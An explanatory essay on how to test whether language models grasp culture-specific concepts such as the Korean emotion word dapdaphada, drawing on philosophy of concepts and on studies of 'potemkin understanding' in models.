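# Testing whether language models grasp culture-specific concepts that English has no word for

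## Missing facts, missing words and missing concepts

A culture-specific concept is a way of sorting people, feelings or acts that is ordinary in one community and not in another. Many of these concepts have a name in their home language but none in English. Korean has an everyday adjective for the feeling of being stuck behind a person or situation that will not give way, and English speakers need most of a sentence to describe it. Researchers have begun to test whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, grasp such concepts. These tests are hard to build because the models have learned from dictionaries, among other texts, and can define almost any word a tester picks. A model that can define a word may still be unable to use the concept as the word's speakers do.

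### Where the models' text comes from

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers set its internal numbers by training it on a very large amount of writing, most of it from the web, and then adjust it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A multilingual model is trained on several languages and can respond in them, as all the well-known chatbots can. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models.

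Models are trained on text from the web, so their training data depends on who writes there. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, count 7,613 documented living languages and report that the overwhelming majority of training text comes from fewer than twenty of them. The number of speakers is a poor predictor of how well a language is represented. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but a minimal presence on the platforms that matter for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a far larger presence than its size would predict. Khanna and Li trace this to the history of keyboards, text encoding, spell-checkers and search ranking, which were developed around Western languages, especially English, and made it easier to write online in those languages. Models then work best in the languages with the most text, so people use them in those languages,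 which reinforces the imbalance.

There is plenty of Korean text online, which makes Korean a fairly easy case for a multilingual model and a useful one for testing.

### A fact, a word, a concept

The simplest thing a model can lack is a fact. Koreans eat songpyeon, a filled rice cake, at the autumn festival of Chuseok, and if a model names some other dish, one sentence would correct the mistake. Factual errors can still be tied to culture. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes an experiment in which Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about casualties in particular airstrikes. The model gave higher death tolls for Israeli strikes when asked in Arabic than when asked in Hebrew. This fault is serious, but it concerns numbers, and speakers of both languages easily understand the question.

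A language can also have a lexical gap, meaning that it has no single word for something that another language names with one. English has no word for iktsuarpok, an Inuit word for the anticipation that makes a person keep going outside to see whether a visitor has come. Scientific American explained it with the example of someone waiting for a pizza delivery, which is easy to understand because most people have done it. Those readers lacked the word, but they either already had what they needed to recognise the feeling or acquired it by reading the sentence.

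Some concepts are interpretive, meaning that people use them to make sense of an experience or a social act, not just to label it. These concepts affect what people notice in a situation, what they expect to happen next and which responses they would find kind or rude. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a concept. As a rough starting point, people have a concept if they can use it to draw inferences, recognise examples and act. Being able to define it is only one sign that they have it.

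The Korean adjective dapdaphada (답답하다) illustrates all of this. Jung, Shin and Bergen (2026), in *EVOKE*, a paired dataset of Korean and English emotion words, define it as the dissatisfaction and discomfort of someone whose expectations are hard to fulfil because of another person's behaviour or the situation. They found no single English word or set phrase for it, and 50 others of their 1,427 Korean words also had no one-word English equivalent. Translators often settle for "frustrating". Gibson, in *Ten Korean Words that Don’t Exist in English*, adds a fact about the word: Koreans also use it to describe a stuffy room. Gibson also gives a kind of case that the word fits, a problem with no good solution, where one cannot work out what to do. Kwag (2024), in *If I Name How I Feel*, a personal glossary of feelings, also mentions communication barriers.

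Dictionaries give the word a broader meaning than that. HangulHanja's *답답하다*, an online copy of the National Institute of Korean Language's entry, marks it as elementary vocabulary and lists five senses, including a lack of air and the dullness of rigid or narrow-minded behaviour. The English definition of the last sense contains a stray "not", so it describes anxiety over a situation that is *not* uncomfortable.

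In an invented example, a woman is on the phone with her father, trying to help him log in to his bank. He will not read out what is on the screen, he insists at each step that he has already done it, and she cannot press the button herself. By the glosses above, she feels dapdaphada. In a second invented version, the father follows every instruction and the login works, but the page shows that the savings offer they wanted closed an hour ago.

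English speakers might well call both endings frustrating. The lapsed offer, though, would be a near miss, a situation that resembles a case of the concept but that competent speakers say is not one. An expectation has failed, but nobody and nothing is still in the way, and regret seems a better name for what she feels. A loose reading of the gloss would still cover the lapsed offer. A test-writer who has not asked Korean speakers can only guess whether they would draw the line there.

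Each kind of gap produces different errors. A model with no record of the stuffy-room use lacks a fact about dapdaphada, and it will fail a question about rooms but perhaps no others. A model that cannot produce the word, but reliably picks out the blocked phone call once someone has described the feeling, lacks only the word. A model that lacks the concept is more troublesome, because it can produce the word, gloss it well and get the stuffy room right, yet still apply dapdaphada wherever an English speaker would say "frustrating". It would classify the blocked login correctly, by luck, and the lapsed offer wrongly. Its mistakes would also be consistent with one another, because its inferences about what caused the feeling and what would relieve it would follow the meaning of the English word.

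### When the gap is in the listener

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker gave the name "hermeneutical injustice" to the harm people suffer when they cannot make sense of an important part of their own experience, or get anyone else to see it, because the shared stock of concepts lacks the one they need. She argues that such gaps arise because groups with little social power have had little say in forming those shared concepts.

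Her best-known example is sexual harassment before it had that name. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after a professor's repeated unwanted advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She had no term for what had happened and gave personal reasons, and her claim failed. Women who heard her story, several of whom had similar ones, met to plan a protest and chose the name "sexual harassment" for what had happened to them. Until then, other people could dismiss such conduct as flirting and call a woman who minded it humourless. The conduct was the same afterwards, but people could now classify it and refer to it in complaints, rules and laws.

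In Fricker's account, neither Wood nor the official in that benefit office had the concept. By contrast, a Korean woman who feels dapdaphada on the phone with her father knows what she is feeling and can convey it to any other Korean with that one word. If she types the word to a chatbot and gets advice for someone who is merely annoyed, the gap is in the model.

People can be listeners of this sort too. In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, a study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) point to the asexual community there, which is still ostracized because the public has not taken in the several online resources that explain the identity. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus uses the term "wilful hermeneutical ignorance" for the stubborn form of this, in which people go on misunderstanding an experience after those who live it have put it into words. Kay and colleagues apply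 the term to developers who leave such faults in their systems even after seeing the evidence.

Only part of the comparison carries over, because a model can't be willfully stubborn. It also isn't obvious that a chatbot's clumsiness does Korean speakers an injustice in Fricker's sense, since there are many of them and, as a group, they have some power. But where the gap lies matters a great deal for testing. Although nobody could have written an answer key for sexual harassment in 1970, Korean speakers can write one for dapdaphada now, and a tester can use it to grade a model's answers.

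### Bias in the design, ignorance in the output

Khanna and Li draw on Helm, Bella, Koch and Giunchiglia (2024) to explain how a model could lack a concept that millions of people use every day. Helm and colleagues argue that language technology can favour some languages by design, which they call language modelling bias. A tool has this bias when the way it is built makes it handle some languages less accurately than others, so that speakers of a neglected language have to leave out part of what they mean to fit the favoured one. Helm and colleagues deliberately limit the term to how people build tools, excluding shortages of text and prejudices within the text.

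Several multilingual word databases attach the vocabulary of every language to a list of roughly 100,000 meanings taken from WordNet, an English resource. Swahili and Japanese each have separate words for raw and cooked rice, but the databases map all four words to the English "rice", and so link the word for raw rice in one language to the word for cooked rice in the other. Korean speakers ordinarily choose between a word for an older brother and a word for a younger one. When Khishigsuren and colleagues (2022) machine-translated an English sentence about a brother three years younger than the speaker, the Korean output described an older brother who was three years younger. A newer system may well get that sentence right, but the error shows how a distinction that English does not require can be lost in translation into a language that does require it.

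Helm and colleagues put much of the blame on research habits. They cite Schwartz, who found that 83 per cent of the papers accepted between 2013 and 2021 at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, were about English, openly or by default. Researchers develop a method on English and then apply it to other languages with little change, often without anyone on the team who can read the results.

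This argument is convincing for databases, because one can open the file and point to the missing entry. It is weaker for language models, which have no fixed list of permitted meanings and could in principle learn dapdaphada from Korean text, regardless of how English divides up the same meanings. For these models, Helm and colleagues offer evidence of subtler biases. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, predicts words better in some word orders than in others, and the usual ways of splitting text into pieces slow down learning in languages with complex word forms. These findings show that some languages are harder for models to learn, but they fall far short of showing that a model lacks any particular concept.

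Kay and colleagues coin the phrase "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where systems that produce text or images misrepresent or erase people's experience because they lack the framework to interpret it. Their example is a slideshow made with the image generator Midjourney, which a blogger wrote about in March 2023. The images show a time traveller taking group selfies in other centuries. Native Americans, Japanese feudal warriors, and Aztec warriors standing next to Spanish conquistadors all smile broadly at the camera. The blogger recognised the smile as a modern American one that doesn't fit historical photographs or cultures where people show their feelings differently.

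It is a memorable illustration but thin evidence. One person picked one slideshow, and people usually smile in selfies. More importantly, a generator that gives everybody a grin when the request leaves the expression open might still produce a solemn face when asked for one. Kay and colleagues also hold that models lack embodied knowledge and cultural history, and that this limitation is inherent in current technology. They may be right, but the pictures cannot establish that.

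The evidence on Korean emotions is firmer. In *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips asked 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers to rate the similarity of pairs of emotions from 0 to 100, using a list of 57 emotions. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 the same task in each language. They compared sets of ratings by correlation, which is 1 when two sets rank the pairs identically and around 0 when they are unrelated. The English and Korean speakers' ratings correlated at 0.72. When prompted in Korean, both models correlated with the English speakers at 0.88, and with the Korean speakers at 0.75 (GPT-4o) and 0.77 (Claude 3.5). The models working in Korean therefore matched Korean speakers only slightly better than English speakers did.

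The models seem to write fluent Korean while still arranging emotions as English speakers do. A small Korean sample doesn't explain this, since each pair had an average of about fourteen Korean ratings and sixteen English ones. But a lean towards English doesn't show that the models lack Korean concepts, and switching the prompt from English to Korean moved both models slightly towards the Korean ratings. The researchers also chose the 57 emotions in English and then had them translated by 25 translators, who agreed on about two thirds of their choices, so some of the distance between the models and the Korean speakers may come from poorly matched words. A list made this way is also unlikely to include a feeling that only Korean has a word for. Both models are now several generations old.

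### Scarce data or a missing concept

A sceptic can say of nearly any result of this kind that a poor score on a culture-specific test may reflect only a lack of data. A model trained on too little text in a language makes mistakes about its grammar, its idioms and its festival dishes. On the sceptic's view, mistakes about an emotion word have the same cause, so more text would fix them and there is no need to explain them by missing concepts.

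This argument has merit, but it treats scarce data and missing concepts as competing explanations when both can be true. Scarce data may be why a model lacks a concept, just as someone who has never heard Korean lacks dapdaphada because they have never been exposed to it. Khanna and Li separately object to the label "low-resource" because they think it makes a shortage look natural when institutions produced it by investing in some languages and not others. Their objection bears on who is responsible for the shortage but leaves open what the model lacks.

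The objection is right that a low score alone does not show that a concept is missing. A model that misreads the Korean of a question will fail it whatever concepts it has. If a model fails a question in Korean but passes it in English, it had the knowledge and did not use it. That is an access failure, which calls for a different remedy. But a general shortage of Korean text is a poor explanation if a model writes good Korean, handles ordinary questions about the father and the bank, and still classifies the lapsed savings offer as dapdaphada after Korean speakers have ruled it out.

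So the tests need to check whether a model that can already gloss dapdaphada sorts situations it has not met before, including near misses, as Korean speakers would. This is a narrower question than whether the model knows about Korean culture. Where the model sorts them differently, the tester needs to be able to show that it lacked the concept, and not just a fact, a word or enough Korean to follow the question.

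## What it takes to have a concept

To show that a model lacks the concept of dapdaphada, a tester needs some view of what having it would involve. Philosophers have offered several, and they disagree about whether any test could settle the question. In *Having Concepts* (2004), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the view that had dominated English-speaking philosophy for decades, which was that people have a concept if they can draw certain inferences with it and can sort the things it applies to from the things it does not. But a tester can at least observe inferring and sorting.

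According to the older, classical theory, a concept consists of simpler concepts that together specify exactly what falls under it (Margolis and Laurence, "Concepts", Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023). For example, BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals). If all concepts were like this, asking for a definition would be a fair test, but very few definitions have survived criticism. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier challenged the definition in 1963, and dozens of attempts have produced no agreed replacement. Yet people use the word "know" competently. A model's failure to define dapdaphada might therefore not show that it lacks the concept, since many Korean speakers might be unable to define the word either.

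### Drawing the right inferences

Christopher Peacocke holds in *A Study of Concepts* (1992) that a concept is defined by the conditions for possessing it. His simplest example is conjunction, which English expresses with "and". A thinker who has this concept finds three inferences compelling without needing an argument for them: from "p and q" to p, from "p and q" to q, and from p and q taken separately to "p and q". The thinker must also find them compelling because of their form, so someone who accepted them only by reflex would not have the concept.

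Few concepts have rules as tidy as these, but Robert Brandom's account in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* also covers ordinary words. He compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things. Both respond reliably, but the parrot does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as following from "That's scarlet". For Brandom, grasping a concept means knowing in practice what follows from applying it and which claims imply that it applies. Many of these inferences depend on what the words mean, not on logic. For example, if Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, then Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and anyone who sees lightning can expect thunder.

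A test along these lines would tell the model that the daughter on the phone feels dapdaphada and ask what else is likely to be true. The model should conclude that something still stands in her way, and that she would feel relief if her father read out the screen. If it then learns that the login worked first time, it should judge the description less likely to be true. Language models are well placed to answer such questions because they learn from the connections between words. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) proposes Brandom's theory as a suitable account of meaning for such models.

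Deciding which inferences are necessary for having a concept is harder. Fodor, in *Unpacking a dog*, his review of Peacocke's book, points out that people who have the concept DOG can infer that a dog bath is a bath for dogs, yet someone could have the concept without knowing about dog baths. If every inference counted, no two people would share a concept, since everybody has some odd beliefs. If only some count, there must be a principle for choosing them, and Fodor doubts that anyone has found one. Even the inference from "dog" to "animal" would fail if dogs turned out to be Martian robots.

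A model that does not know that dapdaphada can describe a stuffy room lacks a fact rather than the concept, but it is hard to say exactly why without a principle for choosing which inferences count toward having the concept. A tester can work without such a principle by asking many questions, giving most weight to inferences that nearly all Korean speakers accept, and checking whether a mistake on one question comes with related mistakes on others.

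### Sorting cases

A recognitional account instead requires that a person can tell cases of the concept from everything else. Nobody can recognise every dog, since some died long ago without trace and others might look exactly like cats. Fodor therefore concludes that the account can require only that people recognise good examples in favourable conditions. The blocked phone call looks like a good example of dapdaphada.

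But good examples are too easy to be a sufficient test. Suppose that dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone who has the concept BARKER but not DOG will sort dogs from other animals perfectly. As Fodor says, the difference depends on what this person would do with a dog that did not bark, or a barking thing that was not a dog. A near miss serves the same purpose in an application test, which presents a new situation and checks whether the model treats it as the concept requires. The lapsed savings offer could be the near miss for dapdaphada.

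Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, shows how easily such a difference can go unnoticed. He imagines a few people whose sense of saltiness responds to salty things but also to things that are acidic, metallic in texture and very cold. They could eat with everyone else for years before a dish with all three of those qualities revealed the difference. Testers should therefore put more effort into finding the right near misses than into adding more ordinary cases.

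Someone can also sort things correctly but draw the wrong inferences about them. Greenberg discusses Tyler Burge's case of a person who knows which objects people call sofas but comes to believe that they are religious artefacts. This person would pass any test that involved sorting sofas from other furniture. And some differences between concepts never show up in sorting. A closed figure with three straight sides always has three angles, so no drawing could reveal whether someone was counting angles or sides.

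### Concepts that people half understand

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a man who has had arthritis for years, knows a good deal about it, and tells his doctor he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts the correction. He had partly misunderstood the concept, but he was still thinking about arthritis. Burge then imagines changing only how other people use the word. The man has the same body and history, but doctors in his community also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. In this case he uses the word correctly when he talks about his thigh, and the thought he expresses is not about arthritis.

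By the early twenty-first century, few philosophers denied Burge's general view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*. The view began when Burge noticed how many words he used without fully understanding them, as he later recalled in a remark quoted in Silva Filho's *Entendimento incompleto e racionalidade*.

On this account, a model that calls the lapsed offer dapdaphada might have the Korean concept but be wrong about it, as the patient was about his thigh, so one wrong answer would not show that the model lacks the concept. Greenberg distinguishes having thoughts that involve a concept from mastering it. Newton had many correct thoughts about the limits of particular series, although his best attempts to explain what a limit is were confused and nobody else at the time fully understood it either. A chatbot that advises people about their feelings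 needs mastery, so a test should measure mastery.

Burge's story also suggests a test in which the tester tells the model that Korean speakers would not use the word for the lapsed offer, then checks whether the model applies the correction to a missed train or a sold-out concert. The tester would have to try some false corrections too, because a model that accepts every correction has not shown that it follows Korean usage.

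Fodor's own account is the least helpful to testers. He holds that having the concept DOG is being able to think about dogs as such, and that this requires no particular inference, definition or ability to recognize dogs. Margolis and Laurence call the related view of conceptual structure atomism. On this view, a concept expressed by a single word has no parts and gets its content from its relation to the world, not to other concepts. An atomist can still use tests as evidence that a model has a concept, but passing them isn't part of having it. If a model's inferences, sorting and advice are all best explained by its using the concept of dapdaphada rather than frustration, that is good evidence that it has the concept, though no single answer is decisive.

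Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can have part of a concept, which affects how to read a test score. In *Metaphysics of concepts*, Bulov treats a concept as one managing ability that coordinates a set of others, and argues that this helps explain partial possession. In *Fodor on Concept Possession*, McGinn replies to Fodor that possessing a concept is more like a state than a skill, and that people do not get better at it. A model that scores 70 per cent might have most of the concept if Bulov is right, but on McGinn's view the score is only evidence of whether the model has the concept at all.

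### The argument from paraphrase

Someone might think that all this testing is unnecessary, since English can describe dapdaphada and models are very good at English. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Every culture-specific concept can be paraphrased in English.
2. Whoever understands the parts of a paraphrase understands the whole.
3. Language models understand the parts.
4. So language models have the concept.

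Even if everything can be paraphrased, a paraphrase settles the typical cases and leaves the borderline ones open. The gloss of dapdaphada clearly covers the father who will not read out the screen, but it leaves unclear whether the word applies to the lapsed offer. One could add that the obstacle must still be there, but then it is unclear whether the word applies when the father has only gone to find his glasses. Each addition settles one case and raises another, and someone who knows the Korean word has to say which additions are right.

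Those who think an English paraphrase can convey a Korean concept can answer that English words are hard to paraphrase too. Nobody has found an agreed paraphrase of "knowledge", so English speakers can grasp a concept even when no paraphrase settles exactly what it covers. A paraphrase can also run to several pages, with examples and counterexamples. This is a good answer, even if the philosopher W. V. Quine and the linguist Anna Wierzbicka give deeper reasons to worry about translation. But a reader of the long paraphrase has to learn from cases that Korean speakers have already judged, whereas a short gloss only requires understanding a few familiar words.

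There is a strong argument that someone who understands the parts of a concept can understand the whole. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and the usual explanation is that people build thoughts out of parts according to rules. This is also how they can understand "brown cow" without being taught the phrase. But people who can recognise examples of each part may not recognise examples of the whole. A typical pet fish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, and people expect it to be brightly coloured, which they do not expect of pets or fish in general. Fodor makes the same point with an invented night-flying bluebird. People see blue best in daylight and spot night-fliers best at night, so skill at both may be useless for finding the bird, which they might recognise most easily by its song. Likewise, a model could handle "discomfort", "expectation"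 and "another person's behaviour" separately and still not know which everyday scenes strike a Korean speaker as dapdaphada.

Fodor uses the pet fish example to argue that having a concept doesn't require recognizing examples of it. On his view, someone who understands "pet" and "fish" understands "pet fish", even if they still have something to learn about pet fish. A defender of recognition can reply instead that the phrase gets its meaning from what its parts refer to, and that the skill of spotting examples is separate. Either reply preserves the step in the argument about understanding a phrase, but neither shows that someone who understands the phrase can sort new cases. Atomism, the view that the concept behind a single word has no parts, creates another difficulty for the argument. If it is right, the concept a reader builds from a long English phrase is different from the single-word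 concept, even if both apply to exactly the same situations. Fodor's example is TWO and THE ONLY EVEN PRIME, which pick out the same number although a child may have only the first.

The most sweeping objection to the claim that models understand the parts comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025). In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that models have no suitable intentions. In their example, Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that without an intention of this kind, nothing determines whether a model's sentence is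 about the animal or the sports equipment.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give reasons for thinking that words can refer with much less. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel alone. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be referring to anyone. Luke, unlike the ants, has a place in a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model trained on that community's writing may have such a place too, but they don't claim that it does.

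The dispute over whether a model's words have meaning matters less for testing than it may seem. If nothing a model writes has meaning, that is equally true of its English "frustrating" and its Korean dapdaphada, so the objection gives no reason to expect worse performance on one than on the other. A more specific worry is that the model has learned the simpler concepts that make up dapdaphada, such as expectation, from English contexts. Communities differ on how much patience a daughter owes her father and what she may expect of him. A model could therefore know the word "expectation" and still misjudge which expectations count in a given community.

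Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the same reasoning implies that every adult English speaker already had dapdaphada before hearing a word of Korean. One could accept this and say that they had the concept without having thought about it. Margolis and Laurence report a similar example from Daniel Dennett: most people believe that zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild, although they have never considered it. But people get the zebra question right as soon as someone asks it. To make the same case for a model, someone would have to check whether it gets the lapsed offer right when asked, and the argument was supposed to make that check unnecessary.

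### Borrowing the concept from Korean speakers

Perhaps a model does not need to work the concept out, because it can borrow it. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet if they point at an elm and say "beech", they have said something false, because they mean the tree that experts call a beech. Philosophers call this deference. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) allows that models could in principle have concepts that match human ones in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the idea that deference can stand in for the missing intentions, because deference itself depends on somebody's intentions. When Sita passes on a remark about a bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, her words take their meaning from what that speaker intended.

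If models can defer, it also matters to whom they defer. English-speaking fans of Korean television might begin to use dapdaphada for any annoyance. If a model trained on both groups' writing used the word that loosely, it would be wrong by Korean speakers' standard but right by the fans'. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, and that this could leave the reference of its words indeterminate. A tester who has Korean speakers write the answer key has chosen one community's standard. That standard may also change. *Technohybridism* (2026) raises the question of how a community's use of words changes once people start reading what models write. If enough Koreans read chatbot prose that mistakenly uses dapdaphada to mean just "frustrating", they could start using it that way too.

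Deference could at most explain why a model's mistakes about dapdaphada are mistakes about *that* concept. It would not improve the model's advice. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, describes "two-factor" theories that accommodate both points. One component of a concept lies outside the person and determines what the concept applies to, while an internal component may help explain how the person thinks. A model might get the external component from Korean speakers but still have the internal component of "frustrating". Tests of inference and sorting provide evidence about the internal component.

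### Learning a feeling from a book

The objection that a model has never felt stuck seems natural, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz's theory of concepts would support it. As Margolis and Laurence explain, he holds that all human concepts derive from perception, and that having one involves simulating the state one would be in if one experienced the thing. On this theory, a system that has only processed text seems poorly equipped to have an emotion concept. Critics reply that perception gives no obvious basis for TRUTH, DEMOCRACY or NINETEEN. PURGATORY is another useful example, since people acquire it from books, stories and sermons.

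Emotions may still be a special case. Fodor notes that someone who sorts pains by the behaviour that goes with them might have only the concept of that behaviour, not the concept PAIN. Similarly, a model might learn exactly which situations Koreans call dapdaphada and have a concept of those situations but not of the feeling. Written tests cannot rule this out, because they describe situations in words and collect answers in words, so the results would be the same either way.

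An English reader who has met dapdaphada only in a book can draw on her own frustration with stubborn people, but she has seen perhaps two examples of how Koreans use the word. A language model has read a great many Korean sentences but has no feelings that anyone can point to. If the reader misjudges the lapsed offer, it will probably be because she has filled in the gloss from her own idea of frustration. Korean friends who corrected her would help with that, but more experience of frustration would not. Her case suggests that learning when Koreans would use the word depends more on exposure to their judgments than on having had the feeling. If the feeling were also necessary, models should keep failing near misses however much Korean they read, and a tester can check whether they do.

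### Five abilities to test

Together, these accounts give a tester five things to look for. Acting is one of them because some concepts seem to give the people who have them reasons to act. Greenberg finds it plausible that someone has mastered CRUELTY only if they treat the cruelty of an act as some reason not to do it. Likewise, someone who has mastered dapdaphada should see that the daughter needs a way past the obstacle, not just sympathy. The questions in the table are invented, and the last column gives one way a model could pass each question without having the concept.

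| Ability | A question about dapdaphada | How a model could pass without the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | What does the word mean? | By repeating a dictionary gloss |
| Inferring | She feels dapdaphada. What would bring relief? | By giving an answer that also fits "frustrated" |
| Sorting | Which of these new scenes would Koreans describe with the word? | By choosing every scene with a disappointed hope, if the set has no near misses |
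| Acting | She tells a chatbot that she feels dapdaphada. What should it reply? | By offering practical tips that suit any problem |
| Withholding | The offer closed an hour ago. Does the word fit? | By refusing the word in every doubtful case |

A tester can block most of these shortcuts by combining questions. Mixing near misses with unusual cases that Korean speakers accept keeps a model from scoring well by applying the concept too broadly or too narrowly. The tester can also present the same scene once as a sorting question and once as a request for advice, then check whether the advice fits the model's classification. Of the five tests, defining the concept is the easiest to pass by repeating other people's words. A model that defines a concept correctly but misapplies it elsewhere may have what researchers call potemkin understanding.

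## Explaining a concept without being able to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where a model's correct answers about a concept make it appear to understand the concept better than it does. The term comes from Potemkin villages, façades that look like settlements. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB stanza. When the researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and when they asked about the result, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

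People who can explain a rhyme scheme and hear that two words don't rhyme do not usually write like this. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore ask why exams can test understanding in people, and what would have to be true for the same exams to test it in models.

### Why a definition is good evidence about people

Their framework starts with all the strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, so it contains both f* and people's misunderstandings. F_l is the corresponding set for language models.

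Nobody can compare an interpretation with f* on every string. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary for people, because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that the three lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and will get the definition wrong too. People can therefore be tested on a keystone, which is a minimal set of strings for which the only interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of them is f* itself.

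Here is an invented haiku: "Rain taps the window / the kettle begins to sing / no one comes to tea". Adding "old" before "kettle" gives the middle line eight syllables and spoils the form. Suppose that people either understand the haiku correctly or misunderstand it in one of two ways.

| Interpretation | "Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" as a definition | The kettle poem | The kettle poem with "old" added |
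|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| A person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| A person who thinks any three short lines will do | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| A model | Valid | Valid | Valid |

Only the person with the correct interpretation accepts the definition, which makes it a keystone. The model also accepts the definition, but it accepts the spoiled poem too, so it has potemkin understanding. The spoiled poem is a potemkin, Mancoridis and colleagues' term for a string on which the model departs from f*, the correct interpretation, despite having passed the keystone.

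A correct definition proves understanding in people because nothing in F_h combines it with the wrong verdict on the poem. It would prove the same about models if F_l contained nothing that F_h lacks. Adding the spoiled poem to the test would catch this particular model, and in an example this small, that near miss alone would be a keystone. But nobody has a list of what is in F_l, so a tester can't know in advance which near misses to add.

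The framework also assumes a single f*. This causes some trouble even for the haiku. English classrooms teach it as 5-7-5 syllables, but Japanese poets count a unit that is often shorter than an English syllable, and a traditional haiku also contains a word that marks the season. Having Korean speakers write the answer key settles whose f* counts for dapdaphada, but not how to handle disagreements among them.

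### Seven models and 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme; nine ideas from game theory; and eleven psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2 per cent of them. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also use that concept.

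They set three kinds of task:

- **Classifying** meant saying whether an example was a true instance of the concept. For each literary and game-theory concept the models judged five true instances and five false ones. Some of these came from poetry competitions too recent for the models to have seen, and economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples. For the biases, the models judged 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the researchers compared the answers with the majority view of three psychologists.
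- **Generating** meant writing an example under constraints. A prompt might ask for one that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- **Editing** meant changing an example so that it became a case of the concept or stopped being one, for instance by filling in a missing part of a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers models give on these tasks after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the error rate for classifying so that random guessing, which gets half the answers wrong, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples, roughly halfway between a perfect score and guessing. They did not double the other two rates, so 0.40 means that 40 per cent of the answers were wrong.

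*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues with some justification that the doubling confuses readers. But it then halves all three rates, which makes the models look much better at generating and editing than they were.

### Which mistakes count

Some of that 27 per cent may reflect debatable labels rather than model errors. In one of the Reddit posts, a 19-year-old says his girlfriend steers conversations towards his interests and always turns her phone away from him. He does not know what is going on or whether she even likes him. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people act mainly from selfish motives while considering oneself fairly objective. Either answer is arguable, and because the label needed only a majority of three psychologists, it could reflect a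 two-to-one split.

The results for separate domains support this suspicion. Psychologists found no mistakes when Claude 3.5 wrote examples of the biases or edited posts to add or remove one, but it disagreed with the labels on 31 per cent of the Reddit classifications. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9 per cent of the game-theory examples, where the answer can be calculated, but 41 per cent of the examples of biases. The samples are small, and each of Claude's perfect scores is based on at most eleven answers.

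Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task, and disputed labels cannot explain those failures because a program marked the answers. However, the prompts included side conditions, such as a ban on repeating numbers in the payoff table. A model could presumably get the concept right and still fail for repeating a number.

Careless mistakes are a harder problem for the framework, because it treats an interpretation as a fixed function. Any wrong verdict makes f differ from f*, so a poet who miscounts her syllables once does not understand haiku by this standard. Models are prone to such mistakes because they process text in chunks of letters and have no direct access to its sound.

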